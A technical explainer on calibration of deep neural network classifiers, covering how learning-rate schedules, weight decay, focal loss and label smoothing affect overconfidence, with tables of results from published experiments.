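The best-known example in a deep network comes from Guo and colleagues. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, a standard type of image network, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and divided the learning rate by ten at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375. Test error and log loss both fell immediately after the first cut. The log loss then rose for the rest of training, while the error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network becomes more accurate by making its probabilities worse.

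On a test set of 10,000 images, lowering the error by two percentage points means 200 more correct answers, so someone who picks the most accurate saved copy of the network will take a late one. Selecting by log loss instead gives a copy from soon after the first cut in the learning rate. In their figure, Guo and colleagues shade the epochs between the best validation loss and the best validation error.

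The curve shows log loss, not ECE, and log loss includes both calibration error and refinement error. Because the error rate fell, the network probably didn't get worse at telling the classes apart, which would make worse calibration the main cause of the rise in log loss. But accuracy is a coarse measure of refinement, so the curve alone isn't enough to confirm this. Later studies measured the quantities that the curve doesn't show.

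### Where the extra loss comes from

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020), Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 150 epochs, 0.01 for the next 100 and 0.001 for the last 100. After every epoch, they calculated the log loss separately for the test images the network classified correctly and for those it misclassified.

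After epoch 150, the test loss rose markedly and test ECE also rose. The whole rise in loss came from the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. The probabilities became more concentrated on a single class for both groups, so the network was growing more confident whether or not it was right.

The final scores of their networks show how large this effect can be. The last column gives the temperature that minimised ECE on validation data, so a value of 2.5 means the logits were about two and a half times too large.

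| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.95% | 4.35% | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 4.89% | 4.41% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 3.86% | 3.23% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 5.00% | 4.52% | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 23.30% | 17.52% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 22.73% | 19.05% | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 20.70% | 15.33% | 2.2 |
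| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 24.52% | 20.98% | 2.3 |

An overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, and these networks have ECEs between 74% and 90% of that limit. If the first network is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 99.4%, while its accuracy is 95%. But a ResNet-50 tested on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, had an ECE of 15%, less than a third of its 50% error rate.

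Mukhoti and colleagues also tried to remove the reward for larger logits by replacing log loss with focal loss. Focal loss multiplies the log loss of each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the true class and γ is a fixed number. With γ = 3, an example at p = 0.95 contributes about 1/8000 of its ordinary log loss, so raising p further barely lowers the total. On CIFAR-10, the last layer's weights were larger under focal loss than under log loss at first, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the log-loss network was becoming miscalibrated.

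With focal loss at γ = 3, the ECE of the ResNet-50 was 1.5% instead of 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 5.1% instead of 17.5% on CIFAR-100. The error rate rose by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.55 points on CIFAR-100. This is fairly good evidence that the late growth of the logits causes the overconfidence, since the architecture and the task stayed the same. The test is imperfect because focal loss is not in general a proper loss and can push confidence below the true frequency. On a two-class sentiment dataset, the same setting had an ECE of 16%, against 7% for log loss, and the best temperature was 0.5, so the model was underconfident.

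### Calibration and refinement error over the epochs

Berta and colleagues tracked both parts of the log loss while training an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. After each epoch, they estimated the two parts using temperature scaling on validation data.

Calibration error was lowest early in training and then rose, while refinement error kept falling and reached its minimum later. The total loss was lowest at an epoch between these two minima. This supports reading the CIFAR-100 curve as a calibration problem, because the network was still getting better at separating the classes after its log loss had started to rise. However, the run exaggerates the effect, because Berta and colleagues left out weight decay to make the growth of the calibration error easier to see.

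They found a similar order on tabular data (tables of numbers and categories). For models with default settings, log loss reached its best value earliest on average, the Brier score somewhat later, and accuracy late. The Brier score limits the penalty for a confident mistake, which may be why it keeps improving for longer than log loss.

Calibration error can reach its minimum before or after refinement error does. In their theory of logistic regression, Berta and colleagues vary the strength of a penalty on the weights instead of the number of epochs. If most input features are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum first as they relax the penalty, in almost every case they computed, and they report that this matches what they see in image recognition. But if a few useful features are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error can reach its minimum first. The penalty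 that gives the best refinement should then leave the logits too small and the model underconfident. They suggest that this might happen in genomics.

### The calibration generalization gap

The difference between training data and new data is central to all of this, and Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, built an account of miscalibration around it. They start from a simple inequality:

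$$\text{test ECE} \le \text{training ECE} + \bigl|\text{test ECE} - \text{training ECE}\bigr|$$

The last term is the calibration generalization gap. The paper makes two empirical claims about networks trained with log loss. The first is that training ECE is usually close to zero, even for networks that still make many mistakes on the training set. The second is that the calibration generalization gap is usually no larger than the gap between test error and training error.

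We would expect the first claim from the scaling argument above, since the best confidence on the training set equals the accuracy there. The second claim is most informative when the training error is well above zero. For example, a network that gets 22% of the training examples and 25% of the test examples wrong should have a test ECE of at most about 3%. For a network with no training errors, the claim is only that test ECE is no larger than test error, which is true of any overconfident model.

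In their main experiment, Carrell and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of image network, to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. In the first run, they trained it on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs. Early on, training and test ECE were both below 5%, although the test error was above 20%. After about 1,000 training steps, the network began to fit its training images much better than new ones, and it gave most of its test predictions a confidence of 0.9 or above. By about step 4,000, the training error and training ECE were close to zero, and test ECE had risen to nearly the test error.

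In a second run, the network trained on fresh images instead of the same 10,000, and its test ECE stayed at or below about 5% throughout. So overconfidence comes from repeating the same examples until the network has fitted them all, not from a large number of training steps alone. Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks for 100 epochs on sets of between 500 and 10,000 images, and the final test ECE rose roughly in line with the final test error. Tripling the number of epochs on a small dataset is therefore likely to cause more overconfidence than tripling the amount of data.

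Carrell and colleagues say that neither claim holds universally, and Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) later found an exception to the first. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, they trained a small network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and recorded its training ECE throughout. The ECE started low, rose in the middle of training and fell again towards the end. They also prove that once every training margin m is positive, the training ECE with K classes is at most K − 1 times the average of e^(−m). With ten classes and no margin below 10, that is at most about 0.0004. A training ECE near zero at the end of a long run therefore follows from large margins, and is little evidence of good calibration on the test set.

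Their results with Muon, a recent alternative to ordinary gradient descent, show this most clearly. Muon produced unusually large margins on the training set, and training ECE fell almost to zero, but test ECE remained high. In some runs test ECE got worse while training ECE improved, so checking calibration only on the training data would miss the problem.

### Step drops in the learning rate

A learning-rate schedule changes the size of the training steps over time. Each step normally uses a small batch of examples (128 images in the CIFAR-10 run of Mukhoti and colleagues), so its direction is partly random. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, a rate large enough for fast early progress is usually too large for training to settle close to a minimum of the loss. The simplest remedy is step decay, which multiplies the rate by a fixed factor, often 0.1, at set points in training.

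Lowering the learning rate can at first improve both accuracy and confidence scores. In the CIFAR-100 run, error and log loss both fell when the rate dropped at epoch 250, and log loss began to rise only afterwards. Stopping soon after the drop would have kept most of the gain in accuracy and avoided much of the rise in log loss.

Logits can grow too large without any drop in the learning rate. The CIFAR-10 network in the 4,000-epoch run and the vision transformer that learned to tell cars from trucks were both trained at a constant learning rate. A drop seems to speed up the growth, which is slightly surprising given the linear theory, where the margin grows with the logarithm of the sum of all the learning rates so far. In the 350-epoch run of Mukhoti and colleagues, 93% of that sum falls in the first 150 epochs. If the network already had every training example right by then, the remaining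 200 epochs would add only about 0.07 to the margin, yet ECE rose during those epochs.

Before the learning rate drops, the large, noisy steps probably keep the network from fitting the whole training set, and the examples it still gets wrong keep the logits small. With smaller steps it fits nearly every example, and the log loss no longer limits the logits. This explanation fits the curves, but it's inferred from several experiments. None of them tested it directly by changing the learning rate while keeping the training error fixed.

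### Cosine annealing and warm-up

Cosine annealing replaces the sudden drops with a smooth decline. If the run has T epochs and a peak rate of η_max, the rate at epoch t is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

The learning rate is 85% of its peak after a quarter of the run, 50% halfway through and 15% after three quarters. The last quarter of the epochs contributes only about 2.5% of the sum of the learning rates, but the network can more easily fit its remaining training examples then because large steps no longer add noise.

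Because T appears in the formula, changing the number of epochs changes the learning rate throughout training. At epoch 100, the rate is 75% of its peak in a 300-epoch run but zero in a 100-epoch run, so a copy saved at epoch 100 of the longer run can't substitute for a 100-epoch run. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that resuming training after the cosine curve ends gives worse results than using a cosine schedule of the full length. So when a search compares 100 with 300 epochs under cosine annealing, any difference in calibration reflects both the extra passes over the data and the changed schedule.

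Warm-up does the opposite at the start of training, raising the learning rate from zero or near zero to its peak over the first few steps or epochs. This helps keep training stable, because large updates can do damage before the gradients have stabilised, and it allows a higher peak rate. Warm-up usually ends long before the network has fitted its training set, so any effect on the final confidence scores would have to be indirect, through the higher peak rate or the better fit. There is little direct evidence on whether warm-up affects those scores.

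There is little evidence on how different schedules affect ECE. Carrell and colleagues trained some architectures with cosine annealing and others with a constant rate, and in both groups the calibration gap stayed below the error gap throughout training. But the groups also differed in network type and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), so their results don't isolate the effect of the schedule. Berta and colleagues used step drops for their main image experiments and cosine annealing for the run described above, where they wanted to avoid sudden jumps in the loss. They report that the schedule influences how calibration error behaves during training, but they give no separate figures for this and list schedules among the "little-explored" influences. A proper test would train the same network for the same number of epochs with several schedules and compare ECE at the end.

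Recent research on schedules has mostly examined how well and how reliably they minimise the loss, which at least helps to predict what a search will choose. Attia and Koren (2025), in *Learning Rate Annealing Improves Tuning Robustness in Stochastic Optimization*, show for a class of simpler problems that schedules which decay to zero are less sensitive to a badly chosen initial rate. If the rate is wrong by a factor of 8, their bound on the remaining loss gets worse by a factor of 8 with a fixed rate, but only by a factor of 2 with a linear decay to zero. A coarse search that tries only three or four rates is therefore more likely to find a good result with a decaying schedule, and may favour it for that reason.

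The best schedule also depends on other settings. *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) notes that researchers broadly agree that warming up and then decaying the learning rate helps, but know very little about the ideal shape between those phases. It finds that weight decay strongly affects which shape is best. If an engineer tests calibration by changing the schedule but not the weight decay, the two settings may be poorly matched in one of the networks compared, and that network's ECE may partly reflect the mismatch.

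### Averaging the weights

Averaging is another way to reduce the noise of large steps. During training the engineer keeps a second copy of the weights, and after each step moves it slightly towards the current ones:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \beta\,\bar{w} + (1-\beta)\,w$$

With β = 0.99, the copy is roughly an average of the weights over the last 100 steps. This copy, called an exponential moving average, makes the predictions. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024), Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx report that averaged models generalise better than ordinary ones and are better calibrated. They also need less learning-rate decay, because the averaging already removes much of the noise.

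So averaging the weights, a change that a search for higher accuracy would favor, also improves the confidence scores. One possible reason is that the random parts of the weights partly cancel in the average, so its norm is typically smaller than those of the individual copies. Another is that the average lags behind the current weights, so its logits stay somewhat smaller while the norm is still growing. Neither effect would help much if the network had already classified every training example correctly for thousands of epochs, since by then all the copies would have large weights.

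The choice of optimiser can also improve accuracy and calibration together. Morosini and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with each of four optimisers, tuning the learning rate separately for each, and used the step that performed best on validation data. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent had the lowest accuracy, 75.2%, and the highest ECE, 8.1%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss, was best on both measures, with 85.0% accuracy and 2.0% ECE. The runs were short, and their accuracies are well below the 95% that long training achieves on the same data, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen after hundreds of epochs.

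## Weight decay and network size

Some of the networks in the previous section trained without weight decay, so nothing held back the growth of their logits except the training examples they still got wrong. Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

$$\text{log loss} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. With ordinary gradient descent at learning rate η, each training step becomes

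$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla(\text{log loss})$$

so every step shrinks all the weights slightly before following the slope of the log loss. At a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the shrinking factor is 0.99995. Over 20,000 steps it would reduce the weights to 37% of their size if the log loss didn't keep pushing them up again.

### Where the logits stop growing

For a single training example with margin m, the log loss raises the margin at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m) and the weight decay penalty lowers it at a rate of λm. The margin stops growing when these rates are equal.

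| Penalty λ | Final margin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.0001 | 7.2 | 0.9993 |

Making the penalty ten times weaker adds a little under 2 to the margin, about as much as training ten times longer without a penalty. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) trained three kinds of deep network on CIFAR-10 and found that the norm of the weights rose steadily without weight decay, but not with it.

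The table also suggests why the weight decay that gives the best accuracy can be too weak for good calibration. Suppose a network gets all its training images right but only 75% of new ones. To be calibrated, its confidence on new images should average 0.75. But networks tend to be about as confident on new images as on training images. *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty* (Joo and Chung, 2020) reports this for a ResNet on CIFAR-100. The penalty would therefore have to bring confidence on the training images down to about 0.75 too. In the single-example model, that takes a λ of 0.23, more than 200 times the value that gives a margin of 5.2. A penalty that strong may keep a real network from fitting its training examples well, which would lower its accuracy. Predictions are correct as long as their margins are positive, so tuning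 for accuracy gives no reason to raise λ that much.

Values of λ are hard to compare between papers because the same number can have different effects under different optimisers. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that adding a penalty to the loss is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly under ordinary gradient descent, once λ is rescaled by the learning rate. This equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its typical size, including the penalty's gradient if the penalty is part of the loss, so weights with large gradients shrink less than they should. The paper's remedy, decoupled weight decay, applies the shrinking factor separately from the gradient step.

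### The experiments of 2017

On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.9% for the old five-layer network and 16.5% for the 110-layer ResNet. The two networks differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show which differences matter. Guo and colleagues therefore varied weight decay, depth, width and batch normalization one at a time.

The best models of 2015 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, used about a tenth as much weight decay as those of earlier years. One reason was batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread during training. It seemed to prevent overfitting by itself, and networks with less weight decay often had higher accuracy.

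Guo and colleagues trained 110-layer ResNets with different amounts of weight decay. The only other protections against overfitting were batch normalization and data augmentation, which makes random changes to the training images. The error was lowest at an intermediate amount of weight decay, but ECE kept falling well beyond that point. ECE rose slightly at the strongest setting, which they suggest may be because so much decay interferes with training. An engineer who chose the most accurate of these networks would have stopped adding weight decay while it was still improving the confidence scores.

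Using somewhat more weight decay may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023), which proposes an alternative training loss, interprets the same plot as evidence that weight decay can improve calibration appreciably with minimal effect on test error.

Guo and colleagues trained ResNets of different sizes on CIFAR-100. They varied the depth with 64 filters per layer (a filter detects one kind of local pattern), then varied the number of filters with the depth fixed at 14 layers. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Larger networks had substantially higher ECE, even though they made fewer errors and so had less room for overconfidence. Guo and colleagues attribute the increase to the logit growth described in the previous section, since a larger network can more easily fit nearly every training example.

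In a six-layer network, batch normalization also improved accuracy slightly but made calibration worse, at both low and high learning rates. Guo and colleagues find it difficult to say why. One possible reason is that batch normalization cancels any change in the overall scale of the weights just before it, so only weight decay on later layers can shrink the logits directly.

Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. Varying one setting at a time gives better evidence than comparing two unrelated networks, but the settings they kept fixed may have suited some networks better than others. A larger network also probably fits its training set sooner, so with the same number of epochs, its logits have more time to grow afterward. Training length could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of size. Later surveys of much larger models also give reason to doubt that size in itself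 harms calibration.

### Penalised logistic regression

Logistic regression is a single-layer classifier, simple enough that the effect of the penalty can be calculated exactly. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) proves that logistic regression without a penalty can be overconfident even when the labels follow a logistic model. It adds that a penalty will generally reduce the calibration error, as long as it shrinks the weights without moving their direction too far from the true one, and that the best penalty strength for accuracy may differ from the best for calibration.

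In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) calculated how overconfident logistic regression is on artificial data with random noise in the labels. In one case, with ten training examples per input dimension and almost no penalty on large weights, its error rate was 17.4%, close to the 17.3% of the best possible method, but it was still overconfident. When there are so few examples that some choice of weights gets every training label right, the weights grow without limit, and an input with a score of 0.75 belongs to the class only half the time.

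They then compared the penalty that minimises the validation error with the one that minimises the validation log loss. The test errors were nearly the same, but in most cases the penalty chosen by error left the classifier significantly more overconfident. But with noisy labels and many examples per dimension, the ranking reversed, and with few examples the penalty chosen by log loss made the classifier mildly underconfident. In the case they examined, both penalties gave better calibration than no penalty, so tuning weight decay for accuracy can improve the confidence scores of a model originally trained without it.

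Berta and colleagues explain why the best penalties differ, using the model with two bell curves. They study the limit in which the number of measurements p and the number of training examples n both grow while their ratio p/n stays fixed. Suppose measurement i differs between the classes by an amount proportional to μ_i and has variance v_i within each class. The ideal weight on it is 2μ_i/v_i, so an equally large difference deserves more weight if the measurement varies less. The weight that training actually produces is, on average,

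$$\frac{b\,\mu_i}{\lambda + c\,v_i}$$

where b and c are numbers that depend on the penalty and the data but are the same for every measurement. Take two measurements with the same μ, one with a variance of 0.1 and the other with a variance of 1, and set c to 1. The ideal ratio of their weights is 10 to 1. The average ratio is 10 to 1 without a penalty, 5.5 to 1 at λ = 0.1 and 1.8 to 1 at λ = 1. The penalty therefore changes the direction of the weights as well as their size. Because the training data are limited, the weights also scatter randomly around these averages, and the penalty affects that scatter too.

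The expertise a depends only on the direction, while calibration requires the norm s to equal a. The penalty λ controls both, and the value that gives the highest expertise need not give the right norm. In the main example from Berta and colleagues, the optimal classifier has an error rate of 10%, there are half as many measurements as training examples, and the variances are spread evenly between almost 0 and 1. The total log loss in this example is lowest at a penalty between the one that minimizes calibration error and the one that minimizes refinement error. They also fitted logistic regressions to 2,000 simulated examples, repeated this 50 times, and found that the results closely matched the theory.

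In this model the error rate and the refinement error both fall as the expertise rises, so a search that selects by accuracy picks the penalty with the lowest refinement error. Whether that penalty is too weak or too strong for calibration depends, as noted earlier, on how informative the features are. The table adds the intermediate case:

| Features | Error that is lowest at the stronger penalty | Model chosen by accuracy |
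|---|---|---|
| Most are about equally informative | Calibration error, in almost all cases | Usually overconfident |
| A wide range from good to poor | Either, depending on p/n and the difficulty of the task | Overconfident or underconfident |
| Mostly poor, with a few good ones | Refinement error | Underconfident |

The top row matches the 2017 experiment, in which the ResNet needed more weight decay for calibration than for accuracy.

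They also calculate that choosing the penalty by refinement error and then correcting the scale of the logits, instead of choosing the penalty by log loss, lowers the log loss by 2% in the main example and by up to 25% for other data where the two best penalties are far apart. These figures come from a single-layer model with idealised data, so deep networks may gain more or less.

A related calculation suggests that calibration error doesn't rise steadily with network size either. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) analysed a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, so only the last layer learns, in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*. They found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. With the penalty optimised at each size, the calibration curve resembled "double descent", a pattern in which an error falls, rises and falls again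 as the network grows.

### Later experiments on weight decay

In 2020, Joo and Chung repeated the sweep on a ResNet with decoupled weight decay. Raising the decay from the usual 0.0001 to 0.001 improved both log loss and ECE. Above that, calibration improved further but accuracy fell, and from 0.003 upwards all the weights collapsed to zero because the decay outweighed the gradient of the log loss. These findings confirm the early result and support the suggestion that very strong decay interferes with training.

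They also used temperature scaling to find how large the logits should have been. At every weight decay of 0.001 or less, the logits were far too large, so none of the values they tried gave calibrated logits without the collapse. They then penalised the logits instead of the weights. The table shows the results for a penalty on the squared size of the logits, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy without → with penalty | ECE without → with penalty |
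|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 94.2% → 94.4% | 4.1% → 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 93.0% → 93.1% | 5.0% → 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 74.6% → 75.8% | 14.0% → 5.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 72.0% → 72.7% | 16.9% → 10.8% |

Accuracy and calibration improved together in all four cases, although the gains on CIFAR-10 were small. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the size of the logits fell from 44 to 11. The conflict between accuracy and calibration therefore seems to arise partly because weight decay can shrink the logits only by shrinking weights throughout the network.

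More recent studies have mostly looked at other kinds of model, and their results are mixed. Graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them, tend to be underconfident. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that weight decay on the last layer acts at each training step like a temperature of 1/(1 − ηλ), which is slightly above 1. This shrinks the logits, as in image networks, but an underconfident network's logits are already too small, so the remedy is less decay on that layer instead of more. On four networks of scientific papers, this change alone gave an ECE about 24% lower, on average, than temperature scaling did. In a test on one of these datasets, reducing the decay in all layers was much less effective and hurt accuracy.

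The best amount of weight decay also changes when several networks' predictions are combined. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) trained groups of four or eight networks and averaged their probabilities. They chose the weight decay that gave the lowest log loss, either for a single network or for the whole group. On three of their four tasks, the best decay for the group was lower than for a single network.

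| Task | Weight decay | Error | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.00075 | 4.09% | 0.129 | 0.9% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.00056 | 4.12% | 0.127 | 0.6% |
| Forest types (Covertype) | 0.000056 | 3.31% | 0.084 | 0.1% |
| Forest types (Covertype) | 0.000018 | 3.16% | 0.083 | 0.4% |
| Molecules (NCI1) | 0.0032 | 19.22% | 0.443 | 3.4% |
| Molecules (NCI1) | 0.0027 | 18.47% | 0.435 | 3.4% |

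On the forest data, weaker decay improved accuracy and worsened ECE, as the 2017 experiment would predict, but only by 0.3 points. On the photographs, it improved ECE and left the error almost unchanged. A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree, so a group can be underconfident even if each network is calibrated. Weaker decay then offsets some of that underconfidence.

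*Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) trained two-class networks with weight decays of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, along with different learning rates and network sizes. Weight decay had no major influence on the results, while the learning rate had a significant one. The smallest of these decays is ten times the usual value for ResNets, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when tuning reduces weight decay to almost zero.

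Too much weight decay can cause overconfidence in a model that uses dropout to estimate its uncertainty. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages the predictions of the resulting thinned networks. The more these predictions differ, the more uncertain the model is taken to be. According to *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), recent work suggests that excessive regularisation makes the thinned networks too similar, so they give similar predictions even when they are wrong. In the theory behind Monte Carlo dropout, the right amount of weight decay also depends on the dropout rate, so tuning one while leaving the other fixed can distort the uncertainty estimates without a visible change in accuracy.

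## Label smoothing

Label smoothing, like weight decay, holds the logits down, but it does so by changing the training targets rather than penalising large weights. With the changed targets, the loss penalises complete certainty even when the network's answer is right. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) credits the method to Szegedy and colleagues, who used it to lower the error of an ImageNet network from 23.1% to 22.8%. It later improved speech recognition and machine translation. Because label smoothing often raises accuracy and adds only one number to choose, it is an obvious candidate for a hyperparameter search.

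### The softened target

Ordinary training gives the labelled class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. Label smoothing takes a fraction ε of that probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the labelled one:

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

Here y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. A common choice is ε = 0.1, which *probly* (2026) uses in its benchmark of uncertainty methods. With two classes, this gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05.

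With ordinary targets, larger logits always lower the loss on an example that the network already gets right, but with softened targets they eventually raise it. For two classes and ε = 0.1, the loss on a correctly classified example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)) + 0.05m, and the second term grows with the margin.

| Margin | Confidence | Loss with ordinary targets | Loss with softened targets |
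|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.363 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.302 |

The best margin is 2.94, where the confidence equals the target of 0.95. With K classes, the best gap between the logit of the labelled class and each of the others is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

For ImageNet's 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 for the correct class and 0.0001 for each other class, and the best gap between the correct logit and the others is log 9001, or about 9.1. Confidence on the training set therefore has a ceiling of about 0.90, however long training lasts.

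The labels themselves may be uncertain. Suppose that among inputs that look alike to the network, a fraction p_k belongs to class k. The average target for class k over these inputs is then (1 − ε)p_k + ε/K. Log loss is proper, so the network minimises it by reporting exactly this average:

$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, a perfectly trained network gives a confidence of 0.73 to an answer that is right 80% of the time and 0.91 to one that is always right. As *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) points out, log loss on softened targets is therefore not a proper loss for the real labels. Someone who knew the true probabilities would score better by reporting different ones.

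The formula never changes the order of the classes when ε is below 1, so the perfectly trained network gives the same answers as before. But its confidence in each answer is too low by ε(p − 1/K), where p is the true probability that the answer is right. If its accuracy is A, its ECE is ε(A − 1/K). For a ten-class problem with 95% accuracy, the ECE is 4.25% at ε = 0.05 and 8.5% at ε = 0.1.

### Less overconfidence or more underconfidence

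Whether smoothing helps depends on how overconfident the network would have been without it. The table compares two hypothetical networks on a ten-class problem, both right on 90% of new inputs. The first has fitted every training label and is just as confident on new inputs, so it always outputs the highest probability its targets allow. The second has not overfitted, and outputs the true probabilities softened by the smoothing. The gaps are average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

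| ε | Overfitted network: confidence | Gap | Other network: confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.955 | +5.5 | 0.86 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | +1 | 0.82 | −8 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | −8 | 0.74 | −16 |

At ε = 0.1, smoothing removes nearly all of the first network's overconfidence and makes the second clearly underconfident. At ε = 0.2, both are underconfident. Real networks tend to fall between the two, because they are less confident on some new inputs than on others.

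Replacing a share of the training labels with random ones makes the average target for each input a mixture of the true probabilities and an even split, as label smoothing does. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) did this to a classifier that was overconfident when trained on clean labels, and the classifier became underconfident.

| Labels made wrong at random | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
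|---|---|---|
| None | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10% | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20% | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40% | −24.3 points | 24.4% |

When 10% of the labels are wrong, ECE barely changes, but the model goes from overconfident to underconfident. The training targets cause only part of this shift. The experiment also fitted its temperatures on data with the same kind of wrong labels, which lowers confidence further. Each result with wrong labels comes from a single run.

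Two sets of measurements on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 show how much the effect of label smoothing depends on the network's ECE without it. Horowitz and Gal found an ECE of 2.5% with ordinary targets and 4.0% with smoothing. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, report 5.9% with ordinary targets, a figure they take from an earlier study, and 3.6% with smoothing at ε = 0.05. The smoothed networks had about the same ECE, but smoothing raised it in the first case and lowered it in the second.

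A likely reason is that Horowitz and Gal kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation log loss, before the logits had grown very large, so there was little overconfidence for smoothing to remove. Both smoothed results are also close to the value of about 4.2% that the formula gives for a perfectly trained network at ε = 0.05 and this accuracy. Bahavan and colleagues split ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts and found that fixed smoothing lowers the overconfident part but substantially raises the underconfident one.

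### The experiments of 2019

The best-known evidence that label smoothing improves calibration comes from Müller and colleagues. They trained three networks with and without smoothing, and also applied temperature scaling to the networks trained without it.

| Task | Network | ε | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing | ECE with temperature scaling instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 0.05 | 15.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
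| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | 0.1 | 7.1% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| English to German | Transformer | 0.1 | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.8% |

All three networks were overconfident without smoothing, which is when smoothing should help. The translation model's ECE is for its next-word predictions. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and not at all on ImageNet.

The translation model also shows that a lower ECE doesn't guarantee a lower log loss. Smoothing improved both its calibration and its translations, but the smoothed model had a higher log loss than the unsmoothed one at every temperature tested.

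Müller and colleagues also looked at what smoothing does inside the network. The last layer computes the logit of class k as x·w_k, where x is the list of features it receives from the layer below and w_k is the list of weights for that class, which they call a template. The squared distance between the two is

$$\lVert x-w_k\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot w_k + \lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every class and the last usually varies little between classes, so a higher logit means the features are closer to that class's template. Ordinary targets only require the features to be much closer to the right template than to the others. Softened targets also require every wrong class to have the same probability, so the features should be equally far from all the wrong templates.

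To see this, they picked three classes at a time and projected the features onto the plane through their templates. Without smoothing, the training images of each class formed a broad cluster. With smoothing, they formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. On new images, these clusters spread towards the centre, so the network still produced a full range of confidence scores. This helps explain how a CIFAR-100 network with only about 72% accuracy can be well calibrated at ε = 0.05, although its confidence ceiling on the training set is 0.95.

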